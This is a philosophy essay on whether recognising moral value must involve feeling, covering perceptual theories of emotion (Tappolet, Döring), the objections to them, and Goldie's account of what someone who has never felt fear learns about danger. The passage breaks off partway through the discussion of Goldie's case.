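# Must Recognising Moral Value Involve Affect? Perceptual Theories of Emotion and Value Learning

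## Recognising value, feeling, and the senses of "must"

People recognise moral value when they notice that a remark was cruel or a verdict unjust. Philosophers disagree about how they do this. On one view, people recognise moral value through feeling, much as they recognise colour through sight, so someone who felt nothing about the verdict would miss its injustice. On the rival view, they recognise it through thought, trained perception or attention, and feeling accompanies the recognition or follows from it. The disagreement belongs both to the theory of emotion and to moral epistemology, the study of how people come to know right from wrong. It also has consequences for those without ordinary human feeling, such as people with reduced emotion or artificial systems that learn from human moral judgements.

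A standard example comes from *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You turn a corner and find some children pouring petrol over a cat and setting it on fire. Harman says you do not have to work out that this is wrong; "you can see that it is wrong".

Harman uses "see" to mean only that someone makes a judgement immediately, without conscious reasoning. A physicist who looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" is making an observation in this sense, and so is the onlooker who judges that the children are doing wrong. The onlooker has to know something about children, cats, petrol and fire to see that the children are burning a cat, and she has to hold some moral view, consciously or otherwise, to see that burning it is wrong. Harman suggests that she has a moral "sense", perhaps the product of her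 upbringing, but he does not settle whether that sense is a matter of feeling. He describes people testing a principle against their feelings about imagined cases, and elsewhere he traces the immediate judgement to moral principles that the onlooker already holds.

Harman was interested in whether there is any wrongness for the onlooker to recognise. The proton helps to explain why the physicist thought what she did, but the wrongness of the burning does not seem to help explain the onlooker's thought, since her psychology and moral sensibility would account for it anyway. Ethics therefore looks cut off from observation in a way that physics is not. Most participants in the dispute over feeling grant that burning the cat is wrong and ask how the onlooker can tell.

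Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, distinguishes three things that happen in the onlooker at once: she sees the children set the cat on fire, she feels revulsion or indignation, and the act strikes her as wrong. She experiences these as a seamless whole. The word "see" does not help to separate them, because people also say they "see" that one claim fails to follow from another, meaning that they understand it. Väyrynen thinks that wrongness never enters her perceptual experience, and that she makes a quick, habitual transition in thought from what she perceives to the judgement that the act is wrong. He and his opponents agree on the three-part distinction. They also agree that the same background beliefs, such as the belief that causing gratuitous suffering is normally wrong, help to shape both her tendency to feel revolted and her tendency to judge. Feeling and judgement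 will therefore occur together in most ordinary cases, whichever of them does the recognising, so their occurring together is poor evidence for either side.

### Tracking, knowing and grasping

The word "recognise" covers three achievements, and someone can manage one without managing all three. The least demanding is tracking, which means reliably sorting cases by whether they have a moral property, whatever else the sorter understands. Suppose a lodger new to the town has memorised what his neighbours condemn, and the neighbours are good judges. He picks out burning a cat as something they condemn, but not a vet's injection, though both hurt the animal. Asked whether the burning is wrong, he says that he has never formed an opinion and knows only what people here object to. He tracks wrongness, at least across the cases he has memorised, without having any moral beliefs.

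Knowing that the burning is wrong takes more, because it requires a true and justified belief. Theories of recognition often disagree about where the justification comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* lists the main candidates for what justifies beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs: sensory experience, an intellectual intuition, or an emotion. Any of these would entitle the onlooker to her belief without her first working it out from a principle.

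Knowing is not tracking with something added, because a person can know a single fact, while tracking concerns a whole range of cases. Suppose a friend whose judgement a neighbour has every reason to trust tells her by telephone that the children did something wrong in the yard. The neighbour may well know that they did, even if she would be very bad at sorting new cases herself. Some philosophers, though, doubt that moral knowledge passes so easily from person to person.

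Grasping is understanding what it is for something to be valuable or wrong, beyond knowing that it is. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, introduces it with an episode from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean, an embittered former convict, steals a coin from an orphan boy because he can. He knows that this is wrong and that he has no excuse, but he shrugs it off. He grasps the wrongness only later, during a night of guilt and shame. Kauppinen compares the change to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white world. Mary can know from her reading that a particular tomato is red, but she learns what redness is only when she sees one. Kauppinen follows Michael Strevens in distinguishing the two states: a true belief needs security to count as knowledge and perspicacity to count as grasp.

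The children in Harman's example may be in Jean's position. Harman considers the possibility that they burn the cat because it is wrong, and remarks that their belief that it is wrong would then explain their act. Such children could know the moral fact and sort other acts correctly too, and one might still want to say that they have not understood it. Or they might understand it and enjoy defying it. The example fits both descriptions, and much of the later argument about emotion and understanding concerns cases that also fit both.

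A person can also grasp what wrongness is without knowing that a particular act is wrong. An onlooker who understands wrongness very well but mistakes the cat for a stuffed toy will not know that anything wrong is happening.

Kauppinen is chiefly interested in what he calls phenomenal grasping, which a person has only if the nature of the property shows up in what her experience is like. Defining grasping this way already makes experience necessary and leaves open only which experience is required. It is safer to begin with the plainer sense of grasping, understanding what it is for something to be wrong, which leaves open whether experience is required at all.

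### Affect, emotion, valence and feeling

"Affect" covers felt, valenced states: emotions, moods, pleasures and pains. Valence is the positive or negative character of such a state, by which it counts for or against its object. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on emotions and moods reports broad agreement that valence distinguishes affective states from others, and defines it as pleasantness or unpleasantness. The onlooker's revulsion is affective, while seeing an unremarkable chair or adding two and two generally is not. Many researchers take moods to last longer than emotions and to lack a clear object, but they have not agreed on what distinguishes the two.

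Philosophy and science have no agreed definition of emotion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), but theorists agree about what a typical episode contains. The onlooker's anger would include an appraisal of the act as an outrage, a pounding heart, an unpleasant feeling, a look on her face, an urge to intervene, and attention fixed on the children and the cat. Theories differ over which of these parts are essential to an emotion. Some choose the feeling, some the evaluation, and some the motivation. The choice affects the question about moral recognition. If an emotion is simply an evaluative judgement, as the judgement theory holds, then it is close to trivial that judging the children's act to be an outrage can involve emotion. Whether the judgement must involve any feeling is still open, so the question is better put in terms of affect.

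Emotions also have objects, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. The particular object of fear is whatever the person fears, such as a bear on the path. Its formal object is the property she implicitly ascribes to the bear in fearing it, namely danger. An emotion is fitting, or correct about its particular object, when that object has the property. The particular object of the onlooker's anger is the children or their act. Its formal object is harder to name, because a common list in psychology pairs anger with slights, and nobody has slighted the onlooker.

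"Feeling" means the conscious experience of an emotion. Researchers disagree about whether emotions can occur without it. One textbook definition allows for unconscious emotions that show up only in behaviour or brain activity, while other researchers, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, use "emotion" only where there is evidence of conscious experience. Much of this disagreement is about words. By the convention used here, a state that functions like an emotion but involves no feeling is "emotion-like" and does not count as affect.

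A person who fears dogs need not be afraid at this moment, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion distinguishes the disposition from the episode. So someone can judge calmly today and still be disposed to feel strongly about such things. Affect is also broader than emotion. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that the relevant experience for the bare badness of something is a felt aversion, which is not an emotion in the strict sense. An onlooker who reports no anger or pity may therefore still have judged with affect.

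### What wrongness depends on

The burning is wrong because of its other features: the cat is in agony, it has done nothing to deserve it, and the children get only amusement out of it. The agony and the amusement are non-evaluative features: one can describe them without saying that anything is good or bad. (Desert is arguably evaluative, and the border is not sharp.) Moral properties depend on features of this kind. Philosophers express part of this idea by saying that the moral supervenes on the rest, so two burnings of cats cannot differ only in that one is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. There could not be a second act exactly like his, with the same sum, method, betrayal of trust and consequences, except that it was right.

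Supervenience describes a pattern without explaining it, and philosophers find it hard to say exactly which properties belong in the base. It still matters for tracking, because if wrongness never varies unless something else does, a sorter that responds only to those other features could in principle classify every case correctly. This does not mean that anyone could write down the pattern or learn it from outside. The dependence also supplies one reply to Harman's worry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin McBrayer argues that perceiving a moral property requires only some non-accidental connection with it, which contact with the features it depends on can provide.

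The onlooker might say that the act is wrong or that it is cruel. Bernard Williams introduced the terms "thin" and "thick" for this contrast in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts, such as "wrong", "good" and "ought", mainly evaluate. A person who hears only that the children did something wrong learns almost nothing about what they did. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "generous" and "selfish", both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a bad act can be selfish only if the agent gave herself some priority over other people. Williams described thick concepts as guided by the world and also guiding action.

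Philosophers disagree about how description and evaluation combine in thick concepts. Someone who rejects a certain sexual morality may know which displays other people call "lewd" without condemning any of them, which suggests that the description can sometimes be separated from the evaluation. Whether "cruel" works like this is less clear, and some philosophers think the evaluation is never part of what a thick word means, only of how people use it. A theory of recognition may succeed for thick concepts like cruelty but fail for thin ones like wrongness. Cruelty, or at least its victims, has a recognisable look, but wrongness covers burnt cats, broken promises and forged accounts, and it is much harder to say what an onlooker could see or feel in all of them.

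### Four readings of "must"

The claim that recognising moral value must involve affect can mean at least four things.

"Must" can mean that people need to feel something each time they judge. This is the strongest reading in one respect, because a single correct judgement made without feeling would refute it. A magistrate who hears her fortieth animal cruelty case of the year and feels nothing in particular looks like a counterexample.

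On a second reading, people need feeling to learn to recognise moral value, though they may later recognise it without feeling. The magistrate who is cool now may have wept over a hurt animal as a child. Harman's remark that a moral sense may come from upbringing is compatible with this reading, since it leaves open what part feeling plays in the upbringing. His comparison with physics points the other way, because the physicist also has a trained "sense" of what should happen, which Harman attributes to long familiarity with theory.

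On a third reading of "must", feeling is part of the concept "wrong", so someone who could not feel anything for or against an act would lack the concept or have it only in part. Before she sees colour, Mary has what Kauppinen calls a partial grasp of the concept of redness. She can draw inferences with it and defer to people who know better, which is enough for her to know that tomatoes are red. If a person without feeling has the same partial grasp of wrongness, she can know moral facts but not fully grasp them. If she has no concept of wrongness at all, she cannot even believe that an act is wrong, because, as Harman notes, nobody can form a belief without understanding the concepts in it.

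The fourth and most modest reading is that humans happen to recognise value through feeling, just as they happen to navigate by sight while bats use echoes. This implies nothing about other kinds of mind. If this is a necessity at all, it differs from the necessity that bachelors are unmarried, which follows from the concepts alone.

The readings overlap. The first two say when feeling comes in, and the last two say what sort of fact its involvement is, so someone could hold that children need feeling in order to learn and add that this is only how human children are made. They still make different claims about each achievement:

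| | Each time | To acquire the ability | For the concept | As human beings do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Nobody sorts acts correctly without a feeling about each one | Nobody becomes a reliable sorter without having felt something about such acts | Reliable sorting takes the concept, and the concept takes feeling | People sort by feeling; another kind of sorter might not |
| Knowing | A moral belief lacks justification unless a feeling supports it there and then | Nobody comes to form justified moral beliefs without a history of feeling | Without feeling nobody has the concept, so nobody can hold the belief | People come to know through feeling; other routes are possible |
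| Grasping | Understanding lasts only as long as the feeling does | A person must have felt it once, and can understand it calmly afterwards | Part of what wrongness is becomes clear only to someone who can feel it | People reach understanding through feeling; a different mind might reach it otherwise |

Different evidence bears on different cells. The magistrate is evidence against the first-column claims about tracking and knowing, but only if she feels nothing, since even a faint aversion would save them. She is not evidence against the second column, because she may have had the relevant feelings as a child. Evidence against that column would have to come from someone who had never had those feelings but still sorted acts correctly. Even that person would leave the third-column claim about grasping largely untouched, because a defender could reply that she sorts acts correctly without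 understanding what she is sorting for. Whether that reply succeeds depends on the account given of what there is to understand.

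## The theory that emotions are perceptions of value

The perceptual theory of emotion holds that emotions are perceptions of value. Milona introduces it in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* with a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Sabine Döring. When a woman feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler, the punishment seems unjust to her, much as it seems to someone looking at a mat that there is a cat on it. If the theory is right, Harman's onlooker may perceive that the act is outrageous by feeling angry about it, without first having to judge that it is.

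### What the theory claims

Milona defines the theory as the view that emotional experiences "essentially involve non-doxastic, affective representations of value". "Non-doxastic" means that the representation is not a belief or judgement. "Affective" means that the feeling itself represents the value, so a full description of what anger is like must mention a wrong. The definition covers only conscious episodes, not dispositions such as a lasting love for a friend. It also leaves open whether an emotion has further parts, such as an urge to act, though Milona reports that nearly all defenders of the theory identify the emotion with the representation of value alone.

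Tappolet (2016) gives the fullest recent defence of this theory in *Emotion and Perception*. She holds that emotions are essentially perceptual experiences of evaluative properties. She writes "perceptual experiences" rather than "perceptions" because people can perceive only what is there, but their experiences can be mistaken, as when a grey cat looks black or a harmless dog frightens someone. In her view, an unfitting fear misrepresents its object.

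Tappolet also holds that emotions represent value without concepts. A person can see a jagged blue mountain range without having the concepts "jagged" and "blue", though she needs both to judge that it is jagged and blue. Likewise, a sparrow can fear a cat without having the concept of the fearsome. Some emotions require concepts of their objects, since nobody can fear a financial meltdown without some idea of what one is, but Tappolet thinks that even then the evaluative part of the emotion is non-conceptual. On this view, a child could experience a punishment as unjust before she could think that it was.

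Döring (2007) also argues, in *Seeing What to Do*, that emotions can justify judgements non-inferentially, that is, without the person having to reason from them. Tappolet holds that a value judgement grounded in an emotion is prima facie justified, meaning justified unless something counts against it. She thinks this follows from her theory of what emotions are, but one could accept the theory and reject the claim about justification. A state might represent acts as unjust but be wrong so often that it gave no one a reason to believe they were unjust.

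Tappolet comes close to describing emotions in this way. Jesse Prinz holds that emotions reliably indicate dangers, losses and offences, but Tappolet objects that they misfire more often than not. She bases her claim about justification on the idea that perception is openness to the world, which supplies first-hand evidence when nothing interferes, rather than on reliability. A philosopher who thinks that justification requires reliability will not find this enough.

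Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) point out in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* that emotions might play the same role as perception in supporting beliefs even if they were not perceptions.

### Fear without a judgement of danger

The best-known argument for the theory began as an argument against a rival. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, attacked the judgement theory. Their definition of a recalcitrant emotion, which Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, takes as his starting point, is an emotion that persists although the person makes a judgement in tension with it. In the case of fear, the argument runs as follows:

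1. According to the judgement theory, anyone who fears a thing judges it to be dangerous.
2. People sometimes fear a thing while judging that it is not dangerous.
3. So, according to the judgement theory, these people judge that the thing is dangerous and also that it is not.
4. These people do not in fact contradict themselves in this way.
5. So fear neither is nor contains a judgement of danger.

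A judgement theorist will resist the fourth step, since people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that the evidence for the extra belief is poor. A phobic person avoids what she fears, but her overall behaviour is less like an ordinary frightened person's than her avoidance suggests. They concede that some cases may not fit the second step. Someone with a "fear of flying" may really suffer panic attacks at the prospect of a flight, and may sensibly fear the panic itself.

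Robert Solomon, who counts himself a judgement theorist, calls emotions hasty and dogmatic judgements that can conflict with a person's considered view. D'Arms and Jacobson class this as "quasi-judgementalism". They apply the same label to the view that a frightened person entertains the thought of danger, or construes something as dangerous, without believing that it is. They ask defenders of quasi-judgementalism to say what this construing is, apart from the fear it is supposed to explain. Tappolet adds that construing something as dangerous takes as much conceptual skill as judging it to be dangerous, so it does not explain how sparrows or infants can feel fear.

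The perceptual theorist instead compares emotions to visual experiences, which can conflict with a person's judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point inwards on one and outwards on the other. Someone who has measured the lines knows that they are equal but still sees them as unequal. She does not contradict herself, because seeing the lines as unequal is different from judging that they are. If fear is a perceptual experience of danger, a person can likewise experience a spider as dangerous while judging it harmless. In such conflicts, the judgement may be the one that is wrong. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his feelings hold him back. Kurth and colleagues report that Tappolet takes Huck's feelings to track his reasons better than his judgement does.

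This is good evidence against the judgement theory, but not against the perceptual theory's other rivals. If fear were a bodily sensation or an urge to flee, it could also outlast a judgement of safety, just as an itch can outlast the discovery that nothing is on the skin. D'Arms and Jacobson, who hold a different theory of emotion, can use the argument against the judgement theory without accepting that emotions are perceptions of value.

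The comparison with illusion also faces an objection, which Bennett Helm and Michael Brady have both raised. Someone who judges a dog harmless and still fears it seems somewhat irrational, and ought to change either the fear or the judgement. But nobody thinks that someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines ought to stop seeing them as unequal. Grzankowski describes judgement theorists as finding too much conflict in cases like the fear of the dog, and perceptual theorists as finding none. He adds that the problem arises even when the emotion changes with the judgement. A walker meets a brightly coloured snake, is frightened, recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, and calms down. A perceptual theorist has to explain why she ought to have calmed down.

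Tappolet answers that our emotional dispositions are plastic. People have little control over an emotion while it lasts, but their dispositions to feel emotions change with upbringing, therapy and surroundings. Even young rhesus monkeys, which seem to have an innate readiness to fear snakes, start to fear them only after seeing other monkeys do so. The visual system is much less flexible. On this view, it makes sense to criticise a person's fear because she can do something about the disposition behind it, but it is pointless to criticise her for an illusion that nobody can train away.

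Plasticity may be necessary for this sort of criticism, but it does not seem sufficient. A short-sighted driver who could get glasses but does not is careless, yet her blurred view of the road is not irrational. And the walker's fear conflicts with her judgement at the time, whatever she might later do about her dispositions. Tappolet acknowledges that fully assessing her answer would require an account of what rational requirements are. Until there is one, recalcitrance supports the perceptual theory over the judgement theory but otherwise counts somewhat against it.

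### How far emotion resembles sensory perception

Tappolet's main argument is a broader analogy between emotions and sensory experiences, in which recalcitrance is one of several similarities. She observes that both are conscious and outside a person's direct control, so nobody can decide to fear a particular dog or to see snow as orange. Things in the world normally trigger both, and both can be correct or incorrect. Both can persist against a person's better judgement. Neither takes part in reasoning as beliefs do, so the only survivor of an avalanche may go on feeling guilty after seeing that she has no reason to. Both also vary by degrees with their objects. A furious bull calls for more fear than a mildly irritated cow, much as different shades of blue call for different colour experiences.

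Taken singly, several of these resemblances prove little. An itch is conscious and involuntary, and an ordinary belief responds to the world and can be wrong. The argument depends on emotions having all of these features together. It also has to survive a list of differences, most of which Tappolet raises herself:

| Difference from sensory perception | Tappolet's answer |
|---|---|
| No organ detects value as the eye detects colour | People sense the position of their own limbs without a proper sense organ, and they perceive speech through sight and hearing together |
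| Emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, and feel more complicated than seeing a field of poppies | Sensory experience is less simple than it looks, and a different feel does not stop a state from being perceptual |
| A person describing her fear mentions her pounding heart, while a person describing what she sees mentions only the thing seen | Tinted glasses alter what seeing is like without altering the thing seen, and people often convey disgust by describing the rotting carcass |
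| Emotions move people to act | The connection is close but not necessary: a cinema-goer can fear a film monster without any wish to escape it |
| Moods, plans and culture shape what people feel | Moods and expectations also direct attention, and so affect what people see |
| One person can feel fear and attraction towards the same thing | A high mountain route can really be both fearsome and attractive |

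These answers rely on a liberal account of perception as "a kind of awareness of things and qualities", which a state can fit without resembling sight in every respect. Tappolet would not much mind if people called emotions "quasi-perceptions", provided they agreed that emotions represent value and are not judgements.

Kurth and colleagues accept that no single difference rules out the identification, but they think the differences form a pattern. Perceptions inform a person about things around her, whereas desires and intentions shape how she responds to what she already knows. Valence, a close tie to action and openness to rational criticism are what one would expect of a state that shapes responses. They also doubt the example of the film monster. The man in the cinema may be merely aroused and startled, or his fear may show itself as freezing in his seat, in which case he has a desire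 to avoid harm after all. (They raise a further objection, that an emotion always depends on some prior perception, belief or imagining of its object, which needs separate discussion.)

Their functional argument would be decisive if no state could both inform and motivate. Tappolet is uneasy about such states and therefore loosens the connection between emotion and motivation. Döring instead values emotions because they both inform and motivate. On her view, a person who perceives in feeling that an act is unjust needs no separate desire to motivate her to oppose it. Perceptual theorists therefore disagree about whether emotion's connection with action is a problem for their theory or an advantage. If Döring is right, though, emotion differs considerably from ordinary sight, and the analogy gives less reason to expect emotions to justify beliefs as sight does.

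### Whether feelings represent value at all

Some critics deny that emotions represent value. Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, starts from the point that people always perceive in some particular way, such as by seeing or hearing, which he calls a perceptual modality. The modality of emotion cannot be any of the five senses, since a person who is both blind and deaf can be afraid, and fear feels nothing like seeing or hearing. The obvious remaining candidate is feeling. But while a visual experience of a red apple presents a red apple, Whiting finds that the feeling of fear is an unpleasant, edgy sensation in the guts and limbs that does not present any object as dangerous.

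A critic might object that a man's smug pleasure on realising that he built a certain house seems inseparable from the thought that he built it. Whiting replies that the smugness belongs to the thought and the pleasure combined, and that the pleasure alone represents nothing. He also denies that the feeling could represent value without seeming to, because he thinks that a conscious feeling just is the way it appears.

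Milona reaches a different result about the same feeling, the edginess of fear. He takes it to combine a sense of danger with a sense of the body's readiness to run or fight. He thinks the first can occur without the second, as when someone fears for his job but sees that he can do nothing at the moment and does not feel edgy. Milona also has a way to avoid the demand for a special modality. A person who sees and hears a barking dog experiences one thing as both brown and barking, rather than having separate visual and auditory experiences. Following Jeff Speaks, Milona takes this to suggest that the senses share a single way of representing and differ in what they represent, and he extends the idea to experiencing a snarling dog as dangerous. If this is right, emotion needs no modality of its own.

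Philosophers who disagree about whether an emotion represents value are unlikely to settle the matter by introspection. In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones propose asking instead whether anything remains unexplained if we deny that the state represents. Certain bacteria contain tiny structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field, so that the bacteria swim down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. The alignment reliably correlates with the direction of such water, and evolution has favoured it for that reason. But the mechanics alone explain why the bacteria swim as they do, and saying that they represent safety below adds nothing. Schroeter and colleagues ask defenders of the perceptual theory to show that emotions are different. The example also shows that a thing can follow what is good for it without representing anything as good.

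Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni offer the kind of explanation Schroeter and colleagues have in mind. They agree that emotions are experiences of value, but they locate the value in the type of attitude rather than in its content. The content of a belief that it is raining is only that it is raining, not that it is true that it is raining. Believing is the attitude of taking that content to be true. In the same way, they think, fear of a dog has only the dog as its content, and fearing is the attitude of taking it as dangerous. The frightened person feels her body prepare to avoid or prevent the dog's attack, and the attitude is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous.

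They make three objections to the perceptual theory, all based on how people ordinarily think. People treat fear, anger and joy as different attitudes, in the way that believing and desiring are different attitudes, whereas the perceptual theory treats them as one attitude with different contents. People also say that one person is angry about the very thing that amuses another, which seems impossible if anger and amusement have different contents. Finally, emotions fade without any apparent change in what the person represents. For example, Maurice has heard Barbara's excellent joke a hundred times and no longer laughs, but he still insists it is funny.

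Milona answers the first complaint by suggesting that fear and anger may be related as seeing and hearing are. If the senses share one way of representing, so can the emotions. Mauro Rossi and Tappolet answer the other two complaints by distinguishing what an emotion is about from everything it represents. The angry person and the amused one are reacting to the same remark, which one experiences as offensive and the other as funny. Maurice used to represent the joke as funny in both judgement and amusement, and now he does so only in judgement. These replies show that the perceptual theory can accommodate ordinary talk, but not that it explains anything the attitude theory cannot. The dispute matters less to the question of recognition than one might expect, because Deonna and Teroni also think that people can apprehend value through emotion when all goes well.

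Ballard (2024) raises a third objection in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, accepting for the sake of argument that feelings represent values and asking why a given feeling represents the value it does. Ballard directs the objection first at Prinz, who holds that each emotion is a perception of a distinctive pattern of bodily changes and represents danger, loss or offence because its function is to detect that thing. Prinz compares an emotion to a driver's radar detector, whose beep represents police radar because radar reliably causes the beep and the makers designed the detector to work that way.

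Ballard objects that the beep could just as well have stood for anything else, including the absence of radar, whereas the feel of disgust seems naturally suited to presenting things as disgusting and badly suited to presenting them as beautiful. The fact that disgust drives people away might explain this. Ballard replies by imagining emotionally inverted creatures, in whom feelings like human disgust present things as beautiful. The reply works only if a feeling's unpleasantness can be separated from its pull on action. Ballard argues that it can, because a reader's pity for Anna Karenina is painful but does not move the reader to help her.

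The full argument applies to every version of the perceptual theory. If the theory is true, it should explain the natural fit between feeling and value. Ballard argues that it cannot do so through either the features of an emotion that determine what it represents or the emotion's other features. The argument may be weakest in its first step, the assumption that the theory should explain this fit. It is hard to say why the look of red should present red surfaces and not green ones, yet few people conclude that seeing is not a form of perception. A defender could treat the fit between disgust and the disgusting as a similar puzzle, but would then have to admit that the theory leaves unexplained something that most people notice about their own feelings. Ballard also considers a more ambitious reply, that feelings represent values somewhat as pictures represent their subjects, so that how an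 emotion feels helps determine what it represents.

On Prinz's version, affect may not be necessary for representing danger. If fear represents danger only as a radar detector's beep represents radar, then a signal without feeling could represent danger equally well.

### One way of perceiving value

Even if the theory survives all these objections, and people sometimes perceive value by feeling an emotion, they may also be able to recognise it in other ways. In fact, the argument from recalcitrance requires that they can, since a person who fears a spider but judges that there is nothing fearsome about it has made a judgement about value that conflicts with her feeling. Ballard makes a related point about a later paper by Prinz and Daniel Shargel, who object that some rival theories would allow a person to represent the same content without any bodily change. Ballard replies that of course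 people can do this, since they do it whenever they simply believe that something is dangerous.

People can perceive many properties in more than one way. They can find out that a table is round, for example, by looking at it or feeling its edge. But sight is the only sense that presents colour, and a philosopher who thinks that recognising value requires affect will want value to be like colour. Tappolet rejects that model. Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire had argued that if emotions presented values as vision presents colours, they would present only dispositions to cause feelings, such as being apt to frighten people, and a thing can frighten people without being fearsome. Tappolet replies that people also see shapes, which are not dispositions of this kind, so emotions may present values in the same way. She uses the comparison only to show that such properties can appear in experience,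 but shape is also the standard example of a property that people can perceive by more than one sense.

Elsewhere, Tappolet does tie value to emotion more tightly. Kurth and colleagues report that she holds that nobody can think about the shameful without having felt shame, although things can be shameful whether or not anyone can feel it. That would make feeling shame necessary for having the concept of the shameful. But this goes further than the claim that shame is a perception of the shameful, which someone could accept while holding that a person who had never felt shame could learn the concept some other way.

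## Goldie on feeling and on seeing what is kind

Tappolet claims that nobody can think about the shameful without having felt shame. This raises the general question of what a person misses about a value if she has never had the matching emotion. The philosopher Peter Goldie had already offered an answer for danger and fear. He argued that someone who has never been afraid can know that a thing is dangerous, but that her first experience of fear will change how she understands its danger. His argument depends on a view about what feelings are.

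### Two kinds of feeling

In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, Goldie (2002) distinguishes bodily feelings from "feelings towards". A bodily feeling is about the person's own body, as when she feels the hairs rise on the back of her neck. A "feeling towards" is about the object of the emotion, which may be a person, a thing, an event or a state of affairs. Her fear of a burglar, for example, is a feeling towards the burglar.

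In his chapter for Solomon's collection *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), Goldie explains how people can learn about the world even from bodily feelings. A woman who wakes in the night with her heart racing may realise that she is afraid and wonder whether a noise downstairs woke her. She can sensibly check, just as someone who feels cold might check whether the heating has gone off. But she can conclude from her racing heart only that something frightening may be nearby, whereas what Goldie calls a "feeling towards" already has a particular object.

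People do not always notice their feelings towards things. Goldie describes a member of a conference audience who drums his fingers and taps his foot while a speaker talks. A friend asks him in a note what is irritating him, and he realises only then that he is irritated. Goldie says the man was feeling irritation towards the speaker all along. If so, the magistrate who reports feeling nothing about her fortieth cruelty case may have feelings about it that she has not noticed.

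Goldie's opponents hold what he calls the add-on theory. They think that fear of a burglar consists of a thought, such as the judgement that he is dangerous, and a feeling that contributes nothing to what the thought is about. Someone who felt nothing could have the same thought. Goldie's main example is Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgements of value and leaves bodily feelings out of her definition of them. In *Getting Feeling into Emotional Experience in the Right Way* (2009), he complains that many philosophers separate feelings from thoughts and perceptions, and so misdescribe what having an emotion is like.

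Goldie himself holds that an emotion's directedness and its felt character are "inextricably linked". In *Affective Perception*, Taylor (2010) makes this claim precise and applies it to certain bodily feelings. Taylor argues that such a feeling could not have exactly the felt character it has without representing exactly what it does, and could not represent exactly that without having that felt character. The model is touch, where someone cannot fully describe how her fingertips feel on a piece of bark without mentioning the bark's roughness.

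Taylor also thinks that Goldie gives the body too small a role. For Goldie, a churning stomach is about the burglar only in a borrowed sense, because it accompanies a feeling towards him. Taylor thinks the churning can itself be a way of perceiving something about the burglar. Matthew Ratcliffe, whose work Taylor draws on, also holds in *Emotional Intentionality* (2018) that many bodily feelings have objects beyond the body. If they are right, Goldie's two kinds of feeling are less distinct than he supposed, but the add-on theory is even less plausible.

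Descriptions of experience will not persuade critics like Whiting, who finds nothing in the feeling of fear that presents its object as dangerous. Goldie therefore needs an argument, and he offers one based on an analogy with colour.

### The scientist who had never been afraid

The analogy comes from Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who grows up without seeing colour. In the version he published in 1982, she is a scientist who has learned from books everything there is to know about colour vision and the physics of colour. When she leaves her colourless room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against materialism, the view that everything is physical. If Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, there would seem to be more to know than the physical facts.

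Goldie draws a different lesson, which he thinks holds even if materialism is true. He thinks Mary gains two new ways of thinking about things she could already think about. She can now think about the experience of seeing red in terms of what it is like, and about the colour itself in terms of how red things look. She could already tell which things were red by measuring the light they reflected.

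*Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts* (Blaiklock, 2023) examines Goldie's parallel case of Irene, an expert on ice who knows every danger of walking on it. Her upbringing was so sheltered that she has never been afraid, though she knows what usually causes fear and how frightened people behave. Then, out on the ice, she feels afraid for the first time.

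| | Mary | Irene |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows beforehand | The physics of colour and the science of colour vision | The dangers of ice and the psychology of fear |
| How she can apply the concept beforehand | She measures the light that a rose reflects and judges that it is red | She considers what could happen on the ice and judges that it is dangerous |
| Her new experience | She sees something red | She feels afraid of the ice |
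| What she learns about the experience | What it is like to see red | What it is like to be afraid |
| What Goldie thinks she learns about the object | How red things look | A new way of understanding what it is for the ice to be dangerous |

Irene can now imagine from the inside how other frightened people feel, and she can think of the ice "with fear". Goldie denies that this is her old thought with a feeling added. He compares the change to coming to see a face in the moon, where the whole surface looks different. His argument, roughly as Blaiklock reconstructs it, goes like this:

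1. To think of the ice as dangerous is to think of it as meriting fear.
2. Before she is afraid, Irene knows what causes fear and what it leads people to do, but not what it is like.
3. By being afraid, she learns what it is like.
4. So she can now think of the ice as meriting a state that feels this way, which she could not do before.
5. So she has a new understanding of danger, and not just her old understanding with a feeling added.
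6. So the directedness of fear and its felt character cannot be pulled apart, and the add-on theory is false.

On Goldie's account, Irene already knew that the ice was dangerous and that it merited fear. He calls this earlier understanding theoretical, and it was good enough for her to apply the concept correctly. Only her way of understanding the danger is supposed to change.

### What Irene learns

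Goldie sometimes compares thinking of the ice as dangerous while afraid with thinking the same thing calmly, and sometimes compares Irene's thinking before her first fear with her thinking afterwards. Michael Brady criticised the first comparison. Someone who is calm now but has been afraid before can think of the ice as meriting the same feeling that a frightened person is having, so it is hard to see why their thoughts should differ in content. Blaiklock agrees, but points out that this objection does not apply to Irene, who has no past fear to draw on.

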